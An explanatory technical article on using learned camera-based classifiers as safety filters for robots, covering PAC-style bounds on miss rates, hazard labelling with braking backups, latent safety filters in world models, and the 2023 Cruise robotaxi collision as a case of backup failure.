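# Using a learned visual classifier to certify that a robot's actions are safe

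## What the classifier does and what a guarantee about it says

A safety filter, which some papers call a shield, checks each action a robot is about to take and substitutes a safer one if the check fails. It switches between two controllers. The nominal policy does the robot's job well, for instance driving quickly to a goal, but may be unsafe, often because it is a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The backup policy is a simple behaviour, such as braking to a stop, that takes over when the filter rejects an action. For robots that perceive the world through a camera, engineers can build the filter around a learned visual classifier, a neural network that takes in the image and classifies the next action as "safe" or "unsafe".

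Such a classifier makes mistakes, but statistical methods can put an upper limit on how often it accepts a dangerous action. This limit covers only one kind of error over one stated population of situations, so it does not guarantee that the robot is safe, and a robot can satisfy it and still hit things regularly.

### One decision, from image to action

Suppose a robot carries parcels along the corridors of an office building. It has a single forward-facing camera, makes ten decisions a second, and brakes whenever the classifier rejects an action.

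The nominal policy takes each new image and proposes an action, such as "continue at one metre per second, bearing slightly left". The classifier takes the image and the proposed action and computes a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the action looks more dangerous. The filter compares this score with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, the filter allows an action that scores 0.05 and makes the robot brake if the action scores 0.35. The next image arrives a tenth of a second later, when a robot moving at one metre per second has travelled ten centimetres.

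It is unwise to read the score as a probability, even though it looks like one. The score means little until someone has checked it against labelled examples. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle which may or may not contain rice. For the arm to go ahead with at most about 12% of the motions that would cause a spill, the threshold on the predicted probability of failure had to be 0.02 with a camera alone. When the network also had a touch sensor, 0.24 was enough.

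A proposed action is dangerous, or a hazard, if the backup policy can no longer keep the robot safe after it. For example, an action can leave the robot 20 centimetres from a chair without touching it, but if the robot needs 40 centimetres to stop, braking can no longer prevent a collision.

Park, Li and colleagues gave an early description of this method in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020, published 2021). A network predicts from camera images whether the robot can still stop safely, and the robot brakes when the network's score reaches a threshold set on held-out data. They tested the method in a simulator of indoor spaces and gave a theorem that limits the share of unsafe runs, where a run is one complete episode from start to goal, stop or failure.

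### Why the check has to be learned

A planner that has the robot's position and speed and the locations of obstacles can check an action by simulation, without a classifier. In the procedure from Bastani (2019), *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, the planner simulates the nominal action for one step, then the backup policy for up to a fixed number of steps. If the simulated robot hits nothing and reaches a state where the backup can keep it safe forever, such as standing still, the real robot takes the nominal action. Otherwise, it uses the backup. Bastani proved that a robot stays safe if it starts in such a safe resting state and follows this rule.

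The proof assumes known, deterministic dynamics and accurate obstacle positions. Relaxing either assumption makes the check harder, even for a planner that works with states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), which allows for random disturbances and noisy sensors, replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability that the backup will succeed.

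The delivery robot is in a worse position because its camera returns a grid of pixels, from which it can't directly simulate braking. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) study the extreme case, in which the engineer has neither a model of how the robot moves nor a model of how a state produces an image. The robot then has to predict its safety from the images themselves.

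Engineers can instead do the checking in advance, while they collect training data in a simulator or an instrumented room. They can carry out an action, apply the brakes, and record whether a collision follows. The image and the action form a training example, labelled with the outcome. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, did this in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Somewhere in the maze is a block that is visible to the camera but absent from the readings of the ball's position and speed. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows. At run time the filter does not need a measurement of the block's position.

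But a learned check can only use what the image contains. If two situations produce the same sensor readings, but an action is safe in one and hazardous in the other, any classifier that relies on those readings will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Kim and colleagues encountered this problem with a robot that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. With both an infrared and an ordinary camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it failed in 85% of trials, because temperature barely shows in a colour image. The delivery robot could similarly fail to detect a very clean glass door.

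### Four outcomes

Each decision ends in one of four ways, depending on whether the proposed action is a hazard and whether the classifier accepts it. Suppose, for illustration, that the delivery robot makes one million decisions, 1% of the proposed actions are hazards, and the classifier accepts 1% of the hazards and rejects 10% of the safe actions.

| | Hazards | Safe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
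| Accepted (robot proceeds) | 100 (misses) | 891,000 | 891,100 |
| Rejected (robot brakes) | 9,900 | 99,000 (refusals) | 108,900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is a hazard that the classifier accepts. A refusal, or false positive, is a safe action that it rejects. The miss rate is the share of hazards that it accepts, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.

It is easy to confuse the miss rate with the share of accepted actions that are unsafe. That share is 100 out of 891,100, or about 0.011%, roughly one in 8,900. The miss rate starts from the hazards and asks how many got through. The other figure starts from the actions that got through and asks how many were hazards, so it also depends on how common hazards are and on how often the robot brakes for nothing. If h is the share of proposed actions that are hazards, m the miss rate and r the refusal rate, then

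share of accepted actions that are unsafe = hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − r)).

If the same robot works in a crowded building where 10% of its proposed actions are hazards, with the same miss and refusal rates, it accepts 811,000 actions, of which 1,000 are hazards. The unsafe share rises elevenfold to 0.12%. The same calculation can be applied to real data from the maze experiment, where 16.8% of the logged actions were hazards and the best learned filter accepted about 2% of hazards and refused 16% of safe actions. At those rates, about one accepted action in 200 is a hazard. The filter's miss rate is only twice the delivery robot's, but its unsafe share is about 45 times the robot's share in its original setting.

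At ten decisions a second, a million decisions take just under 28 hours of driving, so even with a 1% miss rate, the delivery robot accepts a hazard about once every 17 minutes. Neither percentage measures how often this happens.

Most of the methods in this field bound the miss rate. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) set a target for a driver-warning system, which should fail to warn in no more than a chosen fraction of the situations that really are unsafe. They also point out that a system that always warns meets any such target and is useless. Judging whether a filter is useful therefore requires its refusal rate as well as a bound on its misses. In the table, ten of every eleven times the robot brakes, it doesn't need to. In the maze, a filter built on the planner's own latent (the compressed numerical form of the image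 that the planner uses) also accepted about 2% of hazards but refused 30% of safe actions. With that filter, the ball reached its goal in 39% of the episodes where the goal was reachable, compared with 72% with the best learned filter.

### Error level and confidence

Nobody can observe the true miss rate, so engineers estimate it from a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. This set might by chance contain mostly easy hazards, such as large dark furniture in good light, which would make the estimate too low. A careful guarantee therefore gives both an upper bound on the miss rate and a confidence level for that bound. This kind of guarantee is usually called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

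For the delivery robot, the guarantee might be that, with 99% confidence, the miss rate is at most 1%. The 1% is the error level, usually written ε, and is the "approximately" part. It allows the classifier to accept up to 1% of future hazards as safe. The 99% is the confidence, written 1 − δ, and is the "probably" part. It concerns the calibration set. If a thousand teams each collected their own calibration set from the same corridors and followed the same procedure, on average at least 990 of them would end up with a classifier whose true miss rate is 1% or lower. The others would have drawn an unlucky sample and could not tell this from their data. The 99% is not the chance that a given delivery goes well.

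Lowering the error level takes many more test hazards than raising the confidence. Suppose engineers fix a classifier and its threshold, test it on fresh hazards, and find that it catches every one. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would catch n independent hazards in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% once n reaches 459. So 459 hazards without a miss support the statement above. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 688 hazards, while lowering the error level to 0.1% at the original confidence takes about 4,600. All of these test cases must be hazards, which are harder to collect than safe examples.

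Luo and colleagues start from the difficulty that 30 dangerous situations are too few to show with high confidence that a fixed system misses fewer than 5% of such situations, since a system that misses exactly 5% would still catch all 30 about a fifth of the time. They use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from ranked calibration scores. It can give a 5% figure from so few examples because its guarantee is weaker. The 5% is a single probability averaged over both the draw of the calibration set and the new case, with no separate confidence for the calibration set that the engineers actually have. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) notes that adjusting the calculation can recover a guarantee for a fixed calibration set, with its own confidence level.

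Small trials cannot determine either number precisely. Kim and colleagues aimed for 12% with their rice bottle and saw spills in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle. The 95% interval for that result is 6% to 27%, which includes both the target and a rate twice as high.

### One decision, one run, one deployed robot

A guarantee about a classifier can sit at any of three levels, and papers are not always explicit about which one they mean.

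The narrowest guarantee bounds the error on a single decision. If a proposed action is a hazard and comes from the same population as the calibration hazards, the classifier accepts it with probability at most ε. Mootz and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for their camera filter. Because the bound is an average over all hazards, the classifier can still accept one type of hazard much more often than ε. Their filter on the planner's latent accepted 1.8% of hazards overall, close to its 2% target, but 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The latent had failed to retain the block, and the more numerous wall hazards kept the average low.

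A bound on a whole run limits the probability that anything goes wrong between the start of a delivery and its end. A five-minute delivery contains 3,000 decisions, which at the rates in the table means about 30 hazards. If the classifier missed each hazard independently with probability 1%, about 26% of deliveries would include at least one miss. Misses are rarely independent, because successive images show the same chair from almost the same place. If every delivery had exactly 30 hazards, the share with at least one miss could be anywhere from 1%, if all the misses occur in the same 1% of deliveries, to 30%, if no delivery has more than one. The bound on one decision cannot narrow that range. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) makes the same point about predicted trajectories, explaining that a bound at each time step is insufficient when errors can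 be correlated across steps in any way.

*Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (Bray and Cheng, 2026) addresses this problem for modular robots that split and merge. One short test drive informs hundreds of decisions about which configurations can do which jobs, so if each bound is right 90% of the time, at least one is almost certain to be wrong. The paper counts an episode as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe commitment. In simulation, 0.95% of episodes were unsafe, against a limit of 10%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) also treats each run as one data point. It defines a false negative as a failed run in which the predictor raised no alarm before the failure. A 1% false-negative rate by this definition is different from a 1% miss rate per action, although both are called false-negative rates.

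The claim that the deployed robot is safe also covers everything the classifier depends on and everything it was never meant to detect. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) limits its claim to a specified set of objects and treats hazards outside that set as out of scope. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) cautions that changing surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors shift the data, so a guarantee computed on calibration data does not strictly hold in use. Safety also depends on how the robot responds to an alarm. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for evaluating a monitor together with the intervention it triggers, since an alarm is useful only while an effective response is still available.

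Claims at this level also tend to use different units. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses the probability of a dangerous failure per hour and tests its method against a limit of one in a million. A per-hour figure requires an assumption about people's exposure to the robot, and the paper assumes that someone is always within ten metres and is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each operating hour. The delivery robot, with its 1% miss rate, accepts 3.6 hazards an hour. Some of those would cause no harm, because a person steps aside or the nominal policy happens to steer clear, but the miss rate does not show how many.

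## Deciding what counts as a safe action and labelling examples

A miss rate is the share of hazardous actions that the classifier fails to flag, so it depends on which actions the engineers labelled as hazardous. Park and colleagues label an action safe only if the robot hits nothing while carrying it out and can come safely to a stop afterwards. A filter trained on the simplest label, which records only whether the robot hits something during the action, would brake too late.

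### The last frame at which braking helps

A robot that decides to brake travels some distance before the brakes take hold and some more while it slows down:

stopping distance = vt + v² / 2a,

where v is the speed, t the delay between taking the image and the start of braking, and a the deceleration. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.15 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. It covers 15 centimetres during the delay and 25 while braking, so it needs 40 centimetres to stop.

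Now put a chair straight ahead and let the nominal policy keep proposing to drive on. The robot takes an image every 10 centimetres.

| Distance to chair | If the robot brakes at this frame | Contact during the next action? | Can it still stop after the next action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 cm | stops 22 cm short | no | yes: safe |
| 52 cm | stops 12 cm short | no | yes: safe |
| 42 cm | stops 2 cm short | no | no: hazard |
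| 32 cm | hits at 0.57 m/s | no | no: hazard |
| 22 cm | hits at 0.85 m/s | no | no: hazard |
| 12 cm | hits at 1 m/s | no | no: hazard |
| 2 cm | hits at 1 m/s | yes | no: hazard |

The third column, the naive label, changes only at 2 centimetres, when the robot will hit the chair at full speed whatever the filter does. The last column changes at 42 centimetres, in the last frame where a refusal prevents the collision.

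The robot takes ten images a second, but in this approach there is exactly one frame at which refusing is both necessary and still in time to avoid hitting the chair. A refusal at 52 centimetres would also have prevented the crash, but it would count as an unnecessary refusal, which is also an error, because the robot could safely have gone on for one more step. The critical frame occurs much farther from the chair at higher speeds. At 2 metres per second the robot needs 1.3 metres to stop, more than three times as much as in this example, because the braking part of that distance grows with the square of the speed.

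### Recoverable states and the induction argument

Engineers have to specify four things to turn this into a general rule. Mootz and colleagues give a version of the rule that applies to any robot with a backup.

The *failure set* contains every state that counts as a failure, such as one in which the robot is touching a wall. A state here includes everything that affects what happens next, so it covers the positions of obstacles as well as the robot's position and speed. If an action lasts several simulation steps, contact at any point during the action counts as a failure, even if the robot is no longer touching anything by the end.

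The *backup policy* must bring the robot to a *resting set*, a group of failure-free states that the robot never leaves while the backup is in control. For the delivery robot, this means standing still with the brakes on.

The *backup set* contains every state from which running the backup for a fixed number of steps avoids all failures and ends in the resting set. An action is a hazard if it takes the robot outside the backup set.

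Mootz and colleagues call this last set "recoverable", but Park and colleagues use the word slightly differently, in a way that is more convenient for describing a filter. They call a state recoverable if the robot can take the next *nominal* action there and still stop safely. At 42 centimetres from the chair, the robot is in the backup set because it can still brake in time, but its state is not recoverable because driving on is a hazard. The classifier has to identify exactly the states that are in the backup set but not recoverable.

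Suppose that the classifier is perfect and the robot starts in a recoverable state. The classifier accepts the first action, and by definition the robot lands in the backup set. At each later step there are two possibilities:

- The classifier accepts the action. Then the action is not a hazard, so the robot lands in the backup set again.
- The classifier rejects the action, and the robot carries out the first step of a backup run that was going to end safely. The remaining steps of that run are still safe, and one extra step at the end leaves the robot at rest. So the new state is in the backup set too.

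By induction, the robot is in the backup set after every step. Since that set contains no failures, the robot never fails. Rejecting safe actions unnecessarily does not invalidate this argument, although it may keep the robot from making progress.

The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the backup chooses its action from the current state alone. It no longer applies after the first miss, because a robot that has accepted a hazard is outside the backup set. The nominal policy may still steer the robot clear, but the proof does not guarantee it. Mootz and colleagues therefore calibrate their filter only on hazards that begin inside the backup set. Their bound covers the step on which the robot leaves the set, but not what follows.

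### Labelling by running the backup

When engineers label examples by carrying out an action and then braking, they must start each trial inside the backup set and continue until the robot is at rest. If the robot fails during either the action or the braking, they label the action a hazard.

In the maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each. Each action was five pushes on the ball, and the backup pushed against the ball's direction of motion for the length of ten actions. In all 2,500 of the braking runs they checked, the ball had stopped by the end of the run and touched nothing afterwards.

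That check matters because a backup run that ends too early can produce false "safe" labels. If engineers simulated only half a second of braking for the delivery robot, it would still be moving at 0.3 metres per second when the simulation ended, with about two centimetres left to travel. A chair within those two centimetres would be wrongly recorded as avoided. In a static scene, the only drawback of a longer run is the extra computing time, so there is little reason to cut it short.

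How far ahead a safety filter needs to look depends on the danger. Kim and colleagues' filters looked 16 steps ahead in two tasks, but the steps differed in length. The 16 steps covered about one second for the rice bottle and about five seconds for the pan of wax on a hotplate, because wax heats slowly.

They labelled each moment only by whether a failure was already happening, meaning more than five grains of rice outside the bottle or wax above 72°C. They then used a world model, a network that predicts future observations or their compressed form, to predict which actions would lead to a failure. This avoids running the backup for every example and is useful where nobody has a good simulator, as with melting wax, but errors in the world model then affect which actions are judged hazardous.

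Recorded drives are harder to label than simulated ones. A log records what the robot did next, and it usually didn't brake, so someone has to reconstruct the scene and simulate the braking. Drives by careful operators also contain few hazards. Park and colleagues ran the nominal policy in a simulator and used the first unsafe image from each run as their unsafe example. Choosing the first image matters for their bound on whole runs.

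Moving obstacles cause a more basic problem, because the same image and action can lead to a collision one time and not the next. If a person is walking towards the robot, for example, the outcome of braking depends on what the person does. The engineers therefore have to choose what to assume about movement. They can replay recorded movements, simulate many possible ones, or label an action a hazard if any plausible movement leads to a collision. The last option is the most cautious, but in a crowded corridor it could make almost every action a hazard. The engineers also have to decide whether it counts as a failure when a person walks into a robot that is standing still. If it does, standing still is no longer a resting set, and the induction argument fails.

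Even simple labelling rules can go wrong. Mootz and colleagues trained all their networks on labels that counted contacts during braking but not during pushes, so a ball that hit a wall while being pushed and then braked without contact was labelled safe. They evaluated the networks on corrected labels.

A labelling error in the training data makes the classifier worse, but a threshold set on correctly labelled hazards can still limit how many hazards it misses, although the filter will refuse more actions. Errors in the calibration set are more serious. Labelling a safe action as a hazard tends to make the filter stricter than necessary. Labelling a hazard as safe removes it from the set of calibration hazards, and if this happens systematically to one kind of hazard, the resulting bound does not cover that kind.

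### What the backup has to guarantee

All of this assumes that the backup works. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when it doesn't.

A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel includes a reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, when it was travelling at 18.4 mph and was about 6.5 metres from the point of impact. That was the last moment at which a brake request could have prevented the contact. The car started braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

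Whether the car should have avoided her is disputed. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) counters that stopping in time was physically possible. Both can be right, because the car could have avoided her completely only by braking the moment she landed in the lane. To do that, it would have had to react with no time for recognition or anticipate the danger earlier. Koopman points out that it had some basis for anticipating the danger, because almost five seconds before the impact, its own predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with the two colliding. However, its software checked only for conflicts with its own path.

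The backup then failed. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath it. By Koopman's account, it set off again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over. It dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped because her body was resisting the motion and the software detected a mismatch in how the wheels were turning. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

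Cruise's report traces the manoeuvre to two errors. The collision detection system misclassified the impact as a side impact, for which the software was designed to stop the car in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a lane edge was mislabelled in its map, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The US road safety regulator NHTSA's summary of the case quotes Cruise's description of the defect, which is that the car may try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

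Cruise's pull-over served as a backup, although the software was not a learned filter like those described here. The pull-over broke the condition that a robot at rest must stay at rest. It also depended on the car's perception, because pulling over safely requires information about where the car was hit, what is around it and where the lane ends, just after something has gone wrong. A backup that only brakes needs much less information, and in the maze the brake used only the ball's velocity.

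The industry calls the stopped condition that such manoeuvres aim for a "minimal risk condition". Koopman stresses that, despite the name, it is only a stable stop, and the risk need not be minimal. He argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote assistance team.

Stopping is not always the right backup. Kim and colleagues could use it for the rice bottle because an arm that stops moving spills nothing more. But a pan left on a hotplate keeps getting hotter, so the backup has to lift it. The camera-only filter that failed in this task did trigger, often well before the wax overheated, but its learned backup usually left the pan on the hotplate.

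### What an image cannot show

A simulator can label examples using any property of the scene, including ones that the camera cannot detect. If a safe state and an unsafe state look the same to the camera, more training data or a larger network will not help the classifier tell them apart.

The correct label can depend on friction. If the delivery robot's corridor has just been mopped and the deceleration drops by half, the robot needs 65 centimetres to stop instead of 40. At 62 centimetres from the chair it is already too late to brake, though on a dry floor the robot could safely drive on for another two frames. The camera may pick up a reflection on the wet floor, but the wet and dry images may also look nearly identical and have opposite labels.

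Obstacles can also be hidden behind other objects or by the robot itself. In the Cruise collision, the car's own body blocked much of its lidar's view of the pedestrian at the moment of impact. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways missing information can make a filter fail. In an *estimation gap*, as with the wax, the observations don't show whether a failure is happening now. In a *prediction gap*, as with the opaque bottle, a failure is obvious once it happens, but the observations beforehand don't show that it is coming.

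To measure an estimation gap, they scored how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes, from 0 to 1. For the wax, a colour image scored 0.22 and an infrared image scored 0.80. Ordinary accuracy made the colour images seem more informative, because a simple classifier using them was right 87% of the time. But the average of its accuracy on safe examples and its accuracy on unsafe ones was only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The score is a lower bound that depends on the network used to process the image, so a low score suggests but does not prove that the information is absent.

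The same measure can be high even when a model predicts spills poorly. For the rice, the colour camera scored 0.96 because spilled rice is easy to see. But when the researchers tilted a full bottle 50 times, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the motions that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this error only once.

A stricter threshold can make up for the lack of touch data, but it also makes the filter refuse more harmless actions. After calibration, the filters with and without touch let the full bottle spill equally often. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed the motion in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%.

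Earlier images sometimes help. Two consecutive frames can show how fast a person is moving, which a single frame cannot, and if earlier frames show a person walking behind a pillar, the robot can allow for them coming out again. Koopman makes a similar point about the Cruise car, whose recent data indicated that it had probably just struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her.

History helps much less with something the camera never showed. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated vehicle on a hot patch of ground, where colour images showed overheating only after the vehicle had left the patch. Even with five time steps of history, the camera-only model wrongly classified a safe state as unsafe in about 10% of cases, compared with under 3% with infrared. The backup it learned was to stop on the hot patch, where the vehicle would overheat but the images would never show any damage.

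Adding the right sensor is the most direct solution, but the robot may need it only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another model for the wax task that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, as did the filter with a real infrared camera. Training with infrared had taught the model how to respond to the heat, but the colour images still did not show how hot the wax was, so its filter intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures than the one with the camera.

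Sometimes the image contains the relevant information but the network discards it. To test for this, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent classified both scenes the same way in every pair, rejecting the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepting it in both in 116. A filter with its own image encoder, trained only on the safety labels, classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs. Better training can fix this problem, but not a missing sensor, and testing on such pairs is an easy way to find out which of the two problems a robot has.

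### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Even a correct label does not record how severe a failure was or how close a safe action came to failing. In the braking example, a robot that brakes one frame too late hits the chair at 0.57 metres per second, and one that brakes three frames too late hits it at full speed, with about three times the energy, but both are labelled as failures. Stopping two centimetres from a chair and stopping two metres from it are both labelled safe.

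Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, argue that real risk is rarely binary. A person carrying a pot of hot soup calls for a wider berth than a person with empty hands, even at the same distance. Their method, continuous risk assessment, uses a camera and lidar to estimate four kinds of risk for each object: from its motion, from its height or a drop in the ground, from sharp edges, and from heat. For each kind, it multiplies how severe the harm could be by how close the object is likely to come to the robot's route. After an adjustment for uncertain evidence, it combines the four results r₁ to r₄ into one score:

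risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄).

The higher the score, the more strongly the controller steers the robot away from the object. In a simulated restaurant, this controller steered the robot on a larger detour around a person carrying a steaming pot than did a comparison controller that accounted only for the person. On photographs, sharp objects averaged a score of 0.71 and blunt ones 0.58.

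The objection is sound, but the scores are hard to interpret. When the simulated robot passed an obstacle at 0.8 metres per second instead of 0.2, a collision would have had sixteen times the energy, but the score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463. If the system has no usable evidence about one kind of risk, it assumes a value of 0.25. By the formula above, an object with no usable evidence about any kind of risk would score 0.68, well above the average blunt object. The navigation tests were also all in simulation, and the method sets no limit on how often the robot comes to harm.

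One of the tests is weaker evidence against yes-or-no labels than it seems. The comparison controller drove into a shallow hole that the new method avoided, because its definition of an obstacle did not include holes. Adding holes to the failure set would have fixed this. Zheng and colleagues themselves keep a sharp boundary around occupied space that the robot must not cross, and use the risk score to decide how the robot behaves on the safe side of it.

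A bound on the miss rate needs a yes-or-no label, because it depends on counting the hazards and how many of them were missed. Engineers can still preserve some of the detail. They could define separate failure sets for a light touch and for an impact above a certain speed, and demand a lower miss rate for the second, although each set would need its own labelled hazards. They can also train the network on more detailed labels than they use for calibration. Mootz and colleagues trained a separate safety encoder to predict both whether an action was a hazard and how long the ball would take to brake, but the bound on its misses used only the yes-or-no label.

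## Building the classifier and connecting it to the planner

After collecting labelled examples, engineers have to choose the classifier's inputs and outputs and decide what the robot does when the classifier does not certify an action as safe. Researchers have connected learned safety checks to planners in four main ways.

| Design | Input at each decision | Output | Training data | When the answer is no |
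|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching filter | Image and one proposed action | Danger score | Images and actions, labelled by acting and then braking | The backup takes over |
| Trajectory library | Image and a fixed list of trajectories | One score per trajectory | Scenes with a label for every trajectory | The planner uses another trajectory, or brakes if none passes |
| Latent safety filter | Latent of a world model and a proposed action | Smallest safety margin the robot can still hold on to | Recorded images and actions, plus images labelled "failure" or "no failure" | A learned safety policy takes over |
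| Failure detector inside a robot policy | The policy's internal activations so far | Running failure score | Whole runs labelled "success" or "failure" | The robot stops or a person takes over |

The design described so far, a switching filter, is simple and fairly easy to calibrate, but its only alternative to the proposed action is to brake. If a chair blocks the delivery robot's route and the nominal policy keeps proposing to drive straight ahead, the robot will stop in front of the chair and stay there.

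### Choosing from a library of trajectories

A planner with several options can often avoid such dead stops. Suppose the delivery robot stores 64 short trajectories, each an arc with a different curvature and speed. At each decision, the classifier scores all 64 against the current image. The planner discards those that score above the threshold and takes whichever of the rest makes the most progress, so the robot brakes only if none pass. This adds little computation, because the network can process the image once and then produce 64 scores. Labelling adds more work, because engineers have to reset each simulated scene 64 times and run each trajectory followed by braking.

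In *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) built an early system around a fixed library, in this case of movements other cars might make. They chose 17 manoeuvres from more than 140,000 three-second recordings of cars on a US motorway, so that every recording was close to one of the 17. A small network uses measurements of the surrounding traffic, not images, to mark which of these manoeuvres each nearby car might make next. The planner then looks for a path that avoids all the marked manoeuvres.

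The dangerous error in this system is marking a manoeuvre as impossible when the other car then makes it. Chen and colleagues address this after training by lowering the threshold for each manoeuvre until the network marks as possible everything that drivers did in a separate set of recordings. Their training loss includes an extra penalty for a different error, marking a manoeuvre as possible when it would lead to a collision. That penalty makes the predictions less cautious, on the reasonable assumption that drivers rarely choose to crash.

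Chen and colleagues tested the planner in 1,000 simulated trials of 20 seconds each, with three to seven other cars, and counted 7 frontal or side collisions and 20 rear-end collisions. The network could not have missed a manoeuvre in these trials, because the simulated cars chose only from those it had marked as possible. Almost all the collisions happened when other cars boxed in the controlled car and left it no safe path. The planner had no backup for that situation, and its optimiser sometimes had to accept a penalty and break the rule about avoiding other cars. Chen and colleagues note that their random traffic trapped the car more often than real traffic would, but the result still shows that a planner with an error-free predictor can crash if it has no safe path.

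### Learning a safety value inside a world model

A switching filter checks whether one fixed backup could still rescue the robot after an action, while a latent safety filter checks whether any sequence of actions could. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the latent safety filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

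Building the filter takes three steps. Engineers train a world model on recorded images and actions. They then train a small classifier that turns each latent z into a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the image shows a failure and positive if it does not. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, to compute a safety value V. The trials take place entirely inside the world model's predictions, so nothing real gets spilled. The value satisfies

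V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action a. If the model predicts several possible outcomes, the filter averages V over them. V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that it is going to fail whatever it does.

In the earlier braking example, let the margin be the distance to the chair in centimetres, and suppose the robot can only drive on or brake. It needs 40 centimetres to stop, so V is 22 when the chair is 62 centimetres away, 12 at 52, 2 at 42 and −8 at 32. At 42 centimetres the robot is still safe, but driving on would take it to 32 centimetres, where V is −8, so the filter overrides the action. The earlier labels changed at this same frame.

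The two designs differ when the robot can do more than brake to avoid a collision. If a sharp turn at 32 centimetres would clear the chair by 5 centimetres, then V is 5 there, and driving on at 42 centimetres is no longer a mistake. A latent filter can therefore allow more actions than a filter that only brakes. But the robot now depends on a learned safety policy to make that turn, and that policy can be wrong, as when Kim and colleagues' camera-only filter left the pan on the hotplate.

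Neural networks can only approximate V. Nakamura and colleagues solve a slightly altered equation,

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

with γ below 1, because repeated updates then settle on a single answer. For a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, they trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random driving. They started each imagined run from a real recorded image and stopped it after 25 steps, before the predictions could drift too far from anything in the data. On a real arm, the filter let a human operator move an open bag of sweets freely and corrected the motions that would have spilled them. Overall, they report a 63.6% reduction in safety violations compared with a policy that had learned by imitation.

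Nakamura and colleagues note that, even with a perfect solution, any assurance is limited by the training data behind the two learned parts, the world model and the failure classifier. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how, outside that data, a world model may "hallucinate" a safe future for an action that actually leads to a failure. Later filters are more flexible. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid by supplying an image at run time, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) adapts the safety analysis when the world model's predictions are wrong.

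### Forecasting first or predicting directly

World models take a lot of compute to train, and a network could instead predict directly from recent images whether the robot will be safe later. To test whether forecasting the future helps, Mao and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated racing car that should stay on the track, a simulated cart that should keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical "Donkey Car" that should stay in the right-hand lane.

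Their direct predictors map images to a "safe" or "unsafe" label in one pass. Their composite predictors first forecast future images or latents and then classify the forecast. Both kinds predict whether the robot will be safe a given number of steps ahead under its existing controller. Unlike a hazard label, this prediction does not involve a backup. If the controller is about to steer the car off the track, the correct label is "unsafe" even if braking now would easily prevent it. The prediction is useful as an early warning, but it does not identify the last moment to brake.

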